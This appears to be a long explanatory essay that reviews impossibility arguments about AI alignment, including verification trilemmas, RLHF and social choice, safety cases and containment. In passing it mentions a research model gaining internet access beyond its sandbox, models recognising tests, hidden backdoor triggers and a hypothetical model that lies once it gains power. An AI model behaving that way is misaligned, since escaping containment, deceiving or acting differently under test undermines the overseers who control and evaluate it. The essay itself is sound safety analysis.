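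That last reply has held up less well than the others. Coding agents now routinely write and run programs, because that makes them useful. A time limit removes the undecidability, since a program that the operator cuts off after an hour always stops, but it doesn't make the program's effects easy to foresee. CSER also warned that AI systems can be hard to predict in practice even if no theorem makes them so.

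### Building systems that can be checked

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, turn the reply into advice for developers. They recommend starting with parts that have been proved to be aligned and combining them in ways that preserve alignment, rather than building a system first and trying to certify it afterwards. They also recommend making sure that the system always stops.

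An earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), explains why stopping matters. An ordinary neural network always stops, because it gives its answer after a fixed number of additions and multiplications. If its input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and a checker could in principle try them all. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, but the number of inputs can make it impractical. For example, a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, which allows about 10²³⁶ pictures.

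Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the network's output. A program called the judge decides, from each input and output, whether the output is acceptable. If it isn't, the system gives a standard reply that the judge is known to accept. Every output then meets the judge's standard, even if nobody understands the network. The filter takes extra computing time and makes the system somewhat less useful. Melo and colleagues also assume that a perfect judge exists, which leaves out what most people would consider the main problem, writing the judge.

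The scheme is harder to apply to agents. An agent runs a language model in a loop, so a judge that looks at one output at a time can miss harm that only a series of outputs causes. If the loop never ends, the judge may have no final result to examine. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the system into one of a small number of final states, perhaps 32, which human specialists could examine one by one. They suggest 2⁸⁰ steps as a tractable limit on running time, but a computer performing a billion steps a second would take about 38 million years to reach it.

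The paper's published title is accurate if "resolve" is read narrowly. Someone could in principle determine whether a machine that always stops is aligned, but the answer may be that it isn't.

### The alignment verification trilemma

A checker that rejects whatever it can't prove harmless gives up one good property to keep another. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that some such sacrifice is unavoidable, because no procedure for certifying alignment has all of these properties:

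- Soundness: it never passes a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it never rejects an aligned one.
- Tractability: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

For ordinary neural networks, a checker can have any two of soundness, completeness and speed. A checker that rejects everything is sound and fast, and one that passes everything is complete and fast. Programs such as Reluplex and Marabou work through all possible cases, which makes them sound and complete for some simple properties, but they can take exponentially long. For systems that can run any program, Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is both sound and complete, however long it takes, so the claim isn't strictly a trilemma.

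The argument changed a good deal within a few months. The March 2026 version used "generality" where the May version uses "completeness", and it gave three barriers to certification. The one Agarwal later dropped concerned a network's internal structure. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged. Agarwal argued that the original and swapped networks might still differ in alignment, because internal structure determines how a network behaves in new situations, but that a sound checker would have to treat them alike.

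Agarwal was right to drop this barrier. Networks that give the same output for every possible input also behave alike in every new situation, but the evidence in the March version concerned systems that behave alike only during training. In one experiment, an agent in a video game was supposed to learn to fetch a coin, but it learned to run to the end of the level because the coin had always been there. Moving the coin revealed the difference between the two behaviours. The March version also used Rice's theorem, which requires alignment to depend on behaviour alone, so its assumptions contradicted one another.

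The May version keeps two. Agarwal's "semantic barrier" is a limit on computing time. Many neural networks are made of units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit therefore has two states, and a checker may have to consider every combination, which for 300 units means up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that for such networks it is NP-complete to decide whether any input breaks a simple condition on the output. A method that was fast in every case could also be used to solve thousands of other problems quickly. No one has found such a method, and nearly all computer scientists believe that none exists.

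If a system can run any program, Rice's theorem makes the barrier absolute. Some forms of the Transformer can do this in theory. Agarwal concedes that the language models people use can't, because they read a limited amount of text at a time and store numbers with limited precision. The undecidability result therefore doesn't cover them, which leaves the NP-completeness result. That result concerns the worst case, whereas a developer has to verify only one network and can choose its design.

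Agarwal also applies the semantic barrier to every alignment property that some networks have and others lack, which is too broad. Answering 4 when asked for 2 + 2 is such a property, and checking it takes a single run.

The statistical barrier arises because a fast checker can try only a limited number of inputs. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, there is an aligned system and a misaligned one that behave alike on all of them. The checker must then give both the same verdict. A sound checker must reject the misaligned system, so it also rejects the aligned one.

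### Working through the example

Agarwal illustrates the statistical barrier with a tiny classifier that takes a number x from 0 to 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 for at least 95% of the range, so θ must be at most 0.05. A classifier with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 isn't, but their outputs differ only for inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A checker that tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets 1 every time from both.

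Those inputs are a poor choice, however. At x = 0.05, the aligned classifier outputs 1 and the misaligned one outputs 0. A checker that passes a classifier only if it outputs 1 at that point never passes a misaligned one, and it rejects only the aligned classifier with θ exactly equal to 0.05. The guaranteed failure is a single point at the threshold, as with the Defense Trilemma.

Agarwal also proves the stronger result that a checker with n queries must wrongly reject aligned classifiers over a range of thresholds at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide, or 0.05 for nine queries. But the proof fixes the definition of alignment only after the checker has chosen its inputs. A checker that knows in advance that the definition sets the limit at 0.05 can test at that value.

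The checker could also read θ directly. Comparing θ with 0.05 takes one step and always gives the right verdict, so this checker is sound, complete and tractable. Agarwal's definitions allow it, since they give the checker the system itself and set a time limit that depends on the size of the system's parameters. But the proof assumes the checker can only try inputs and look at the outputs. The March version did list limited access among its conditions. The statistical barrier therefore applies only to checkers limited to queries, such as an outside tester who can use a model but not inspect it.

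For a developer with full access, only the semantic barrier remains. That barrier is enough to establish the trilemma for the networks and conditions that Katz and colleagues studied, because it rules out a checker that is sound, complete and fast. But Agarwal also claims that everyone faces two independent barriers, so that removing one would leave the other intact. That claim fails for this developer, because a fast method for NP-complete problems would allow a checker that reads the parameters to verify those conditions quickly.

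None of this makes a large model easy to certify, because nobody knows which patterns among its billions of parameters amount to alignment.

### The Alignment Trap

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) goes much further than Agarwal and calls perfect safety through machine learning logically impossible. The paper starts from an "Enumeration Paradox". Yao argues that developers use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules for a task, but that to teach a system to be safe, they would need examples covering all the rules. This overlooks networks' ability to generalise. Nobody can write down the rules for recognising a handwritten 7 either, yet networks read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy, and the remaining errors aren't the result of a paradox.

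Yao then offers five mathematical "pillars". Only one of them has a sound proof:

| Claim | Support | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems take up no volume in the space of possible systems | A proof with an error | An arbitrarily small change can make any safe network unsafe |
| Checking that a system is safe is intractable | A valid proof | The checker may not tolerate even one bad input |
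| Nobody can collect enough examples of rare disasters | A sketch, and a theorem that depends on the claim about volume | Systems learn about disasters only from real ones |
| The rules of safety don't fit into any feasible network | A sketch without figures | Safety consists of a vast number of unrelated rules |
| Training for capability works against safety | A sketch | Learning broad patterns erases the exceptions that safety needs |

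In the proof about volume, a network's margin is how far it is from becoming unsafe, and the network counts as safe if its margin is at least ε. Yao argues that a tiny change to the parameters can always push a safe network's margin below ε. That may be true when the margin is exactly ε, but the margin varies smoothly with the parameters, so a network with a margin of 2ε stays above ε under any small enough change. The safe networks surrounding it therefore take up volume.

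Yao's own experiment also suggests that safe systems take up some volume in parameter space. Of 50,000 simple systems with random parameters, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard rate below the chosen limit of 1%. Random sampling would almost never find even one if safe systems took up no volume. A supporting theorem, meant to extend results about perfect safety to systems with a small permitted error, also contains a mistake. Its proof treats the systems that meet a looser limit as a subset of those that meet a stricter one, when the reverse is true.

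The valid proof shows that no checker of perfect safety can be fast in every case, assuming that a famously hard problem in logic has no fast solution. Given a formula with m variables, each true or false, one can build a system that acts safely when the formula comes out true and unsafely when it comes out false. This system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ combinations, so a checker that was always fast would solve the hard problem of deciding whether a formula is true for all of them.

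The result also holds if the checker tolerates some errors, as Yao stresses, but only for tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ. A single bad input among 2ᵐ already exceeds such a tolerance, so the checker still permits no bad inputs.

According to Yao, society will demand an error rate of at most one in a billion from powerful AI, and the proof covers this demand. For inputs of m bits, the proof applies to error rates below 2⁻ᵐ, and one in a billion is that low only if m is 29 or less. There are about 540 million different 29-bit inputs, and a computer can try them all. For larger inputs, the theorem doesn't apply at that tolerance, and random tests can provide evidence. If n independent tests produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so showing that it is below one in a billion takes about three billion tests. That is a lot of tests, and they have to resemble the inputs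 the system will meet in use, but running them would take less time than the age of the universe, which Yao suggests such checks could exceed.

According to another theorem in the paper, a secret trigger can hide dangerous behaviour from any checker. But in Yao's construction, the system misbehaves on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would miss the problem less than one time in a thousand. A trigger that responded only to one secret password would be far harder to find. Reading the program might not help much, because the program could store the password in scrambled form.

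The remaining claims are plausible descriptions of difficulties rather than proofs. Rare disasters produce few examples, but pilots practise engine failures in simulators, and developers can write examples of disasters that have never happened. The claim about capability implies that safety gets worse as models improve. As far as the sandbox tests can show, that didn't happen between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. The proof checker Lean would reject the backwards comparison, and Yao wrote in June 2025 that the core theorems were being checked in Lean.

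Yao ends with a trilemma between limiting what AI systems can do, accepting risks that nobody can verify, and finding new methods that make systems safe by construction. Melo and colleagues recommend something close to the third option. That option wouldn't be available if alignment were really a logical contradiction.

### Finite tests and infinite situations

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, makes a simpler argument in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. People can put a language model into endless situations, but researchers can test only a few. In Arvan's example, a model might have learned to tell people the truth, or it might have learned to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then to lie. Both rules fit everything anyone could have observed before that date, so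 no test could have told them apart. Arvan concludes that aligning AI is impossible.

The logic is right, and it doesn't depend on the date, which has since passed. It goes back to David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that no amount of past experience proves anything about the future. In the twentieth, Nelson Goodman invented the colour "grue", which applies to green things examined before some date and to blue things not examined before it. Every emerald seen so far fits both "green" and "grue". Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey lists this problem under induction.

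If the argument ruled out trusting AI systems, it would also rule out trusting aircraft. Every flight so far is consistent with the hypothesis that all airliners will lose their wings next Tuesday. Engineers reject that hypothesis because they know how the wings are held on and that nothing in the metal depends on the day of the week. Their confidence comes from combining this understanding with test flights.

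The argument would also rule out trusting people, who can be honest for decades and then steal. Arvan accepts that people are "adequately aligned" and credits the police, the military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. He thinks AI needs something similar. But the evidence that policing works on people is also finite. If that evidence is enough to conclude that policing keeps people honest enough, then finite evidence about AI systems must also give some support for trusting them.

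The argument has force as a claim about current evidence rather than about logic. Recent models often identify a situation as a likely test, which an aircraft cannot do. As Arvan points out, no safety test has given a model real power over humanity, so the tests leave out the situation that people worry about most. Nobody understands the inside of a language model as well as engineers understand a wing. Arvan dismisses research that tries to improve this understanding, arguing that it too can examine only a tiny share of situations. But a network that follows the rule with the date in it must differ somewhere in its parameters from one that is simply honest, just as the classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 do. Finding that difference would be extremely difficult, but it wouldn't require waiting for the date.

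### What developers rely on instead

Researchers have proved narrow properties of small neural networks. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex on prototype networks, each with 300 units, that steer drones away from other aircraft. They proved, for example, that a network always advises a sharp right turn if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. Faster tools, such as α-β-CROWN, calculate how far the output can move while the input varies within some region. They never certify a false statement, but they fail to prove some true ones. In Agarwal's own demonstration, on a network with two inputs, 32 hidden units and one output, the certified part covered 49% of the region. For the image classifiers in the RobustBench table, such proofs also come with much lower accuracy.

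For large models, developers are turning to safety cases, which airlines and nuclear plants have used for much longer. A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model can't cause serious harm during training", then divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so that a critic can see which part is weak. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. The documents should cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of incidents where a model misbehaved. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee, and it doesn't expect to match the rigour of aviation soon.

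OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the safeguards such a case would draw on. During research, models stay in sandboxes. Once staff start using a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely, and after release the company adds protection against misuse. A model must pass a review before each of these steps. In September, OpenAI paused its most advanced training for eleven days after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, OpenAI's strongest models keep testing the barriers, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

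These measures resemble the stricter kind of containment that Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem does not rule out. The barriers also block many harmless actions, such as looking up a fact online, so nobody has to predict everything a model might do. These measures don't prove that the model is contained, and the pause followed a failure of containment.

A company that writes its own safety case has an interest in the conclusion, so outside review matters. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.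 It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also saw examples, left out of the public version, which suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence indicated.

An argument that rests on a model's lack of capability no longer holds once a more capable model arrives, and Anthropic released one in November. The review still shows the value of outside reviewers, who found the weak part of the argument partly because they could see information the public couldn't.

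### What cheap proofs change

Formal verification used to take so much expert labor that few projects could attempt it. Verifying an operating system took experts years, but that is changing fast. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, finished the computer-checked version in 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

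Machine-checkable proofs help with the trilemma in a way that none of these papers considers. A developer can deliver a system together with a proof that it meets some specification, and a program such as Lean can then check the proof. This arrangement is sound and tractable, because a correct checker never accepts an invalid proof and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. It isn't complete, because a good system may have no proof of reasonable length, or none that anybody has found. But a developer needs only one useful system that passes, so completeness is the easiest of the three properties to give up.

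The obvious place to start is the ordinary software around a model, such as the sandbox, the program that grants permissions, and the mechanism that stops a job, because engineers can specify exactly what it should do. A computer can check a statement like "No data leave this machine except through this channel", and a proof of it holds whatever the model's goals are. The proof still depends on assumptions about the hardware and the people who hold the passwords.

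Proofs about the model itself also need a precise statement of what to prove, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't supply one. Axiom's agents had such a statement because mathematicians had agreed decades ago on what a finite simple group is. No comparable definition exists for "doesn't manipulate people" or "does what its users want". Melo and colleagues assume that the judge already contains one, and Agarwal assumes a score that measures alignment. The check in the threshold example is easy because someone has already decided that θ may be at most 0.05. To write an equivalent requirement for a chatbot, people would first have to agree on how it should behave.

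## Representing many people's preferences in one model

People disagree about how a chatbot should behave, so developers ask many of them and combine their judgments. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on raters' comparisons of responses. The reward model gives each response a single score, however much the raters disagreed about it. Turning disagreement into a single score is a form of voting, and Kenneth Arrow proved the best-known impossibility theorem about voting in 1951. The recent "RLHF trilemma" is a much bolder claim than Arrow's theorem and has no proof.

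### From comparisons to a score

The reward model assumes that a rater's choice between answers X and Y depends only on the gap between their scores:

chance that X wins = 1/(1 + e^−(score of X − score of Y))

If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one, and if the scores differ by 1, it predicts a 73% chance for the higher-scored answer. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the comparisons as well as possible. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, the scores rank the answers in the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda score is its chance of winning against a randomly chosen rival.

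Suppose a user asks whether to quit a job to write a novel, and five raters compare three answers: plain advice, a list of pros and cons, and a clumsier rewording of the same list. Three raters prefer the advice to both lists, the other two prefer both lists to the advice, and all five prefer the original list to the rewording.

| Answer | Against the advice | Against the list | Against the rewording | Average |
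|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| List | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rewording | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The scores that fit best are about 1.55 for the list, 1.24 for the advice and 0 for the rewording. The reward model therefore ranks the list first and predicts that 58% of raters prefer it to the advice, when only 40% do. Without the rewording, the advice would have won by 60% to 40%.

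The next stage of RLHF can magnify such gaps. In the ideal case, it multiplies how often the model gives each answer by a factor proportional to e^(k × score), where k is larger if the developer lets the model drift further from its original behaviour. If k is 10 and the model used to give the list and the advice equally often, it ends up giving the list about 22 times as often as the advice.

Near copies matter because language models produce many of them. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone still has to decide how to measure closeness. They also point out that many developers replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice and treat the disagreement as noise. This may look like routine data cleaning, but it can change which answer wins. In this example, it would put the advice first again, since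 the advice wins both of its contests.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow considered rules that turn any combination of individual rankings into one group ranking. If there are at least three options and at least two voters, no such rule meets all of these conditions, which Uhlmann (2023), in *Is Arrow's Dictator a Drinker?*, sets out in similar words:

- Unanimity: if every voter prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y.
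- Independence: the group's order of X and Y depends only on how each voter orders X and Y, and not on what anyone thinks of Z.
- No dictator: no voter's preferences always become the group's.

This is a trilemma in the strict sense, because any two of the three conditions can be satisfied together. Copying one voter's ranking satisfies unanimity and independence. The Borda count satisfies unanimity and has no dictator. A rule that ignores the votes and always returns the same ranking satisfies independence and has no dictator.

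Uhlmann objects that a "dictator" in Arrow's sense may only happen to agree with the result. But Arrow's dictator gets their way under every possible combination of votes, which can't be a coincidence.

Majority voting on each pair meets all three conditions, but it doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose the third answer to the would-be novelist is a question about their savings, and three raters rank the answers like this:

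| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advice | List | Question |
| 2 | List | Question | Advice |
| 3 | Question | Advice | List |

The advice beats the list, the list beats the question, and the question beats the advice, each by two votes to one. Each rater's preferences are consistent, but the majority's form a cycle. Under RLHF, each answer wins half of its comparisons, so all three get the same score and the model keeps giving each one as often as it did before.

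*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that such cycles become almost certain as the number of raters grows, but that can't be true in general. If raters ranked three answers at random, the chance of a cycle would level off at about 9% as more raters were added. It would approach 100% only as the number of answers grew.

Real preferences aren't random. Suppose the answers range from cautious to blunt and each rater prefers answers closer to their own ideal. Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majority voting among an odd number of such raters never produces a cycle. Arrow's theorem assumes that the voting rule must handle every possible combination of rankings, so it may not apply where people disagree on a single scale. It is more likely to apply to a general chatbot, whose users disagree about tone, length, politics and much else.

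In the ideal case, RLHF meets Arrow's unanimity and non-dictatorship conditions but not independence, which is why the rewording could change the order of the other two answers. Real RLHF can also fail unanimity, because a reward model's parameters affect all the scores at once, so it can't set each answer's score separately.

For example, imagine a reward model that can score answers only by length. Every rater prefers a 300-word answer to a 110-word or 100-word one, and prefers the 100-word answer to the 110-word one. The model fits these preferences best by rewarding length, so it ranks the 110-word answer above the 100-word one, although every rater prefers the opposite. Real reward models use far more than length, but Halpern and colleagues report a proof that the same failure can occur in any model that adds up fixed features with adjustable weights, under all the usual training methods.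 They also report a later extension to more flexible models.

People also apply Arrow's theorem where it doesn't fit. Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, infer from it that no debate procedure for AI agents can guarantee a fair outcome. But the theorem is about combining rankings, while their agents gave reasons and bargained over amounts of hospital resources. In their experiment, two agents could reach an allocation that met fairness criteria neither would have met alone.

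### The RLHF trilemma

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a workshop paper on the complexity of perfect alignment, claim that no RLHF system can have all of these properties:

- ε-representativeness: the developer's estimate of how much people value the model's behaviour, on average over the whole population, is off by at most ε.
- Polynomial tractability: the amount of data and computing grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.
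- δ-robustness: if something disturbs the system, such as poisoned data or a change in how people use it, the average value stays above an acceptable minimum with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

They say they prove that a system with the first and third properties needs a number of operations that grows at least as fast as

κ × 2^d / (ε² × n × δ)

where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe a context and κ is a further factor. At 50 dimensions, 2^d is already about 10¹⁵.

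Elsewhere in the paper, n is the size of the population. If it means the same here, the limit falls as the population grows, so representing ten times as many people would take a tenth of the work. The paper argues the opposite, that large populations make the problem hard.

Sahoo and colleagues also don't prove the trilemma. They label their main claim an "Informal Trilemma Statement" and support it with sketches of what goes wrong when a developer gives up each property in turn. In the limitations section, they refer to "complexity sketches" and concede that their worst-case reasoning may be too pessimistic. Yet on the workshop's checklist, they answered yes when asked whether every theoretical result came with a complete and correct proof. No later version with a proof seems to have appeared.

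### How many people a developer has to ask

A short calculation, which isn't in the paper, shows how little the first definition demands. Take one finished model, and let each person's value for its behaviour be a number from 0 to 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, if a developer asks m people chosen at random, the chance that their average misses the population's average by ε or more is at most

2 × e^(−2mε²)

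For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, the number of samples m must be at least ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400. This number is the same for a town or the whole world, just as an opinion poll doesn't need more people in a larger country. Sahoo and colleagues say global representation requires 10 million to 100 million samples.

The definition also measures the wrong thing. It measures whether the developer knows the average, not whether the average is high or anybody is left out. A model that everyone hates is perfectly representative if the developer knows they hate it. A model that half the population loves and the other half can't use is also perfectly representative, as long as the developer estimates the average correctly.

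The definition of robustness has a similar weakness, because it covers disturbances drawn at random rather than chosen by an attacker. If testers could recognise every failure and saw none in about 3,000 random disturbances, they could conclude with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in a thousand. A chatbot that gave everyone the same harmless reply could satisfy all three definitions if the acceptable minimum were low enough.

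The calculation with 18,400 people leaves out three difficulties of real training. One is that a developer compares many possible models, and the estimate has to be right for all of them. The number of people needed grows slowly with the number of models, reaching about 87,500 for a million models, but training a large network searches through vastly more than a million.

If people's preferences in each of 2⁵⁰ contexts were unrelated, a developer would have to ask about each context separately, which would take exponentially many questions. But someone who likes polite answers about cooking probably likes them about gardening too. A proof of the trilemma would have to show that preferences lack this kind of structure, and the paper contains no argument that they do.

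The third difficulty, probably the most serious in practice, is biased sampling. The average of a thousand randomly chosen people would be within about 0.043 of the true average. Sahoo and colleagues think that current systems, with about a thousand raters, are off by more than 0.3 across cultures. If so, the error comes from who the raters are, and hiring more people from the same places wouldn't help.

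Biased judgements are just as hard to fix with more data. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) studies raters whose answers are misleading in some contexts. It concludes that a developer who can recognise those contexts needs only a moderate number of extra comparisons there. But under the paper's own definitions, raters could lean towards answer A whether A or B is better. The comparisons would look the same in both cases, so collecting more of them can't show which answer is better, and the developer needs some other kind of evidence.

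Dishonest raters are easier to deal with, at least when ratings are averaged. If values lie between 0 and 1, 5% of raters can shift the average by at most 0.05, although Sahoo and colleagues write that robustness collapses when about 5% of ratings are corrupt. Those raters could do more harm by concentrating on one topic. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules under which nobody gains by lying. Its main example picks one rater at random and follows that person's wishes, which removes the incentive to lie but ignores everyone else.

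### One name for several trilemmas

Other papers already treat the RLHF trilemma as established. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) counts it among "existing alignment impossibility results" and proposes another, the Coherence Trilemma, as a hypothesis.

Sahoo and colleagues call their claim the "Alignment Trilemma", but at least two other papers use that name for something else. Raheja and Pochhi (2025), in *The Alignment Trilemma*, use it for a conflict between direct alignment, capability preservation and meta-alignment. The concern with capability preservation is close to the worry about an alignment tax.

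*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) presents a third trilemma, which concerns whether a training method improves the score it aims at, whether that score measures what people care about, and whether the improvement lasts under new conditions and attacks. The paper describes the trilemma as "an engineering checklist, not as an impossibility result" and adds that a method can improve all three in a particular setting. This makes it the most modest of the three trilemmas and the easiest to defend. A claim that "the Alignment Trilemma" rules something out therefore can't be assessed without knowing which one the writer means.

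### What comparisons can't show

Some limits on learning from comparisons have been proven, and the most important concerns how strongly people feel. Suppose a chatbot can give a short or a detailed answer to a medical question. For 30% of users, the detailed answer is worth 1 and the short one is worth 0. The other 70% mildly prefer the short answer, which is worth 0.2 to them, while the detailed one is worth 0. Averaged over all users, the detailed answer is worth 0.30 and the short one 0.14.

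*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses a model in which people choose an answer more reliably the more strongly they prefer it. The chance that a user picks X over Y is 1/(1 + e^−β(value of X − value of Y)). With β = 5, users who need the detailed answer choose it more than 99% of the time, while the others choose the short one 73% of the time. The short answer wins 51% of all comparisons, so a developer who goes by the comparisons picks it, even though its average value is less than half that of the detailed answer.

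A more sophisticated method wouldn't help if each person makes only one comparison, because the same data could come from users who all value the short answer 0.01 more than the detailed one. The short answer would also win 51% of the time in that case, and it would be the right choice.

Gölz and colleagues call the best possible average value divided by the average value achieved the distortion, which is 0.30/0.14, or about 2.1, in this example. They prove that with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

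(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

For β = 5 this is about 2.5, so in the worst case a method gets only about 39% of the best possible average.

Nash learning, an alternative to RLHF, achieves this limit. When β is large, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad. If the developer also keeps the model close to its original behaviour, as developers normally do, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

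*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, again including Haghtalab, soon softened that last result against the standard method. It traced the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the original model tends to give. If the two match, RLHF with a cap on its rewards is as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor. Developers can largely arrange this match by asking raters to compare the model's own answers.

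The limit for all methods also depends on how developers collect the data. Two answers will each win half of the comparisons if half the users strongly prefer one and half the other, but also if nobody cares which they get. If developers ask each person twice, those with strong views will repeat their choice, while the indifferent will often switch. This works only if people decide afresh each time. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what kinds of people the population contains. But the method has to keep each person's answers together, and standard RLHF pools them. In Gölz and colleagues' analysis, extra comparisons per person therefore don't improve the worst case for RLHF or Nash learning.

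### Alternatives to a single reward

One score can't satisfy a divided population, even with perfect information about people's values. Sahoo and colleagues report that Chakraborty and colleagues proved in 2024 that a single reward can't represent diverse preferences. In the medical example, a reward model can rank the short answer above the detailed one or below it, but some users need the first order and others need the second.

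Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, models several groups of users and maximises the value for whichever group does worst. This is how the alternatives work out for the two groups in the example:

| Method | How often it gives the short answer | Value to the 70% | Value to the 30% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with strong optimisation, or Nash learning | Always | 0.20 | 0 | 0.14 |
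| Highest average | Never | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Max-min | 83% of the time | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| A different answer for each group | Only to the 70% | 0.20 | 1 | 0.44 |

Max-min ensures every group gets something, but the average is well below the best possible. It ignores group size, so a group of 1% counts as much as one of 99%. It also requires comparing how much an answer is worth to different people, and rankings alone aren't enough for that.

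Nash learning addresses cycles instead. It uses no reward and looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in direct comparisons. For the three raters whose preferences formed a cycle, this means giving the advice, the list and the question a third of the time each. Any other mixture of the three then wins against this one as often as it loses. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because a mixture isn't a ranking.

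The drawback is that two people with the same question may get different answers by chance. Nash learning also doesn't help minorities when there is no cycle. If one answer beats every other, even by 51% to 49%, the model always gives that answer. In the example with five raters, it would always give the advice, and the clumsy rewording would not change that. In general, however, near copies can still change the mixture.

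Giving different answers to different groups does best in the table. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows how to learn to do this from one comparison per person. The groups can overlap, so a user may count as both young and an expert. The method achieves Gölz and colleagues' best possible guarantee for every group at once, and does better for groups whose members mostly agree.

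They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using six groups that included the whole population. Its distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Choosing a coffee at random gave 1.12, so the worst-off group did better with a random coffee than with one chosen for the average drinker. The simulated choices had no noise, and the theory provides no guarantee in that case, so even Nash learning did far better than its worst case.

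The developer has to choose the groups beforehand and know which ones each user belongs to, so users lose some privacy. Small groups also require a lot of data. To get the same guarantee for a group that makes up 1% of the population as for the whole population, the developer needs about a hundred times as many comparisons in total. If group membership doesn't help predict what people want, the worst case doesn't improve. Halpern and colleagues add that a model fitted closely to each user may reinforce the views that person already has.

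*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes parts of this research as not yet settled practice.

Giving each user a different answer works well for questions that affect only that user, such as how to make their coffee. But if a chatbot explains to one user how to break into a car, the car's owner has an interest in the answer too, so developers still need one rule for everybody on requests like that.

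## AI systems that train on their own output without human input

Every way of combining people's preferences needs people to state them, which is slow and expensive. Some researchers therefore build AI systems that write their own exercises, attempt them and learn from the results. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that such systems can't stay safe. Their "self-evolution trilemma" is the claim that no society of AI agents can have all of these properties:

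- Continuous self-evolution: the agents keep learning and improving through their interactions.
- Complete isolation: they get no human annotation or other outside intervention.
- Safety invariance: they stay aligned with human values throughout.

If the three properties really conflict, this is a trilemma in the strict sense, because any two are possible together. A frozen model is isolated and stays as safe as it was, people can in principle keep a learning model safe by correcting it, and an isolated system can certainly learn without supervision.

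### How the argument measures safety

Wang and colleagues treat a language model as a probability distribution, which gives a probability to every text the model could produce. They suppose that there is also an ideal distribution, π*, in which each text has the probability it should have by human standards. Nobody can write π* down, but nearly all of its probability falls on safe texts. The measure of safety is how far the system's distribution P is from π*, according to a formula called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

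D(π*‖P) = sum over all texts z of π*(z) × log(π*(z)/P(z))

The divergence is zero if the two distributions match. It becomes very large if the system almost never produces something the ideal system would often produce.

Suppose there are only three possible replies to a dangerous request:

| | Refuses | Suggests a safe alternative | Gives harmful help | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0 |
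| Model A | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.57 |
| Model B | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.64 |

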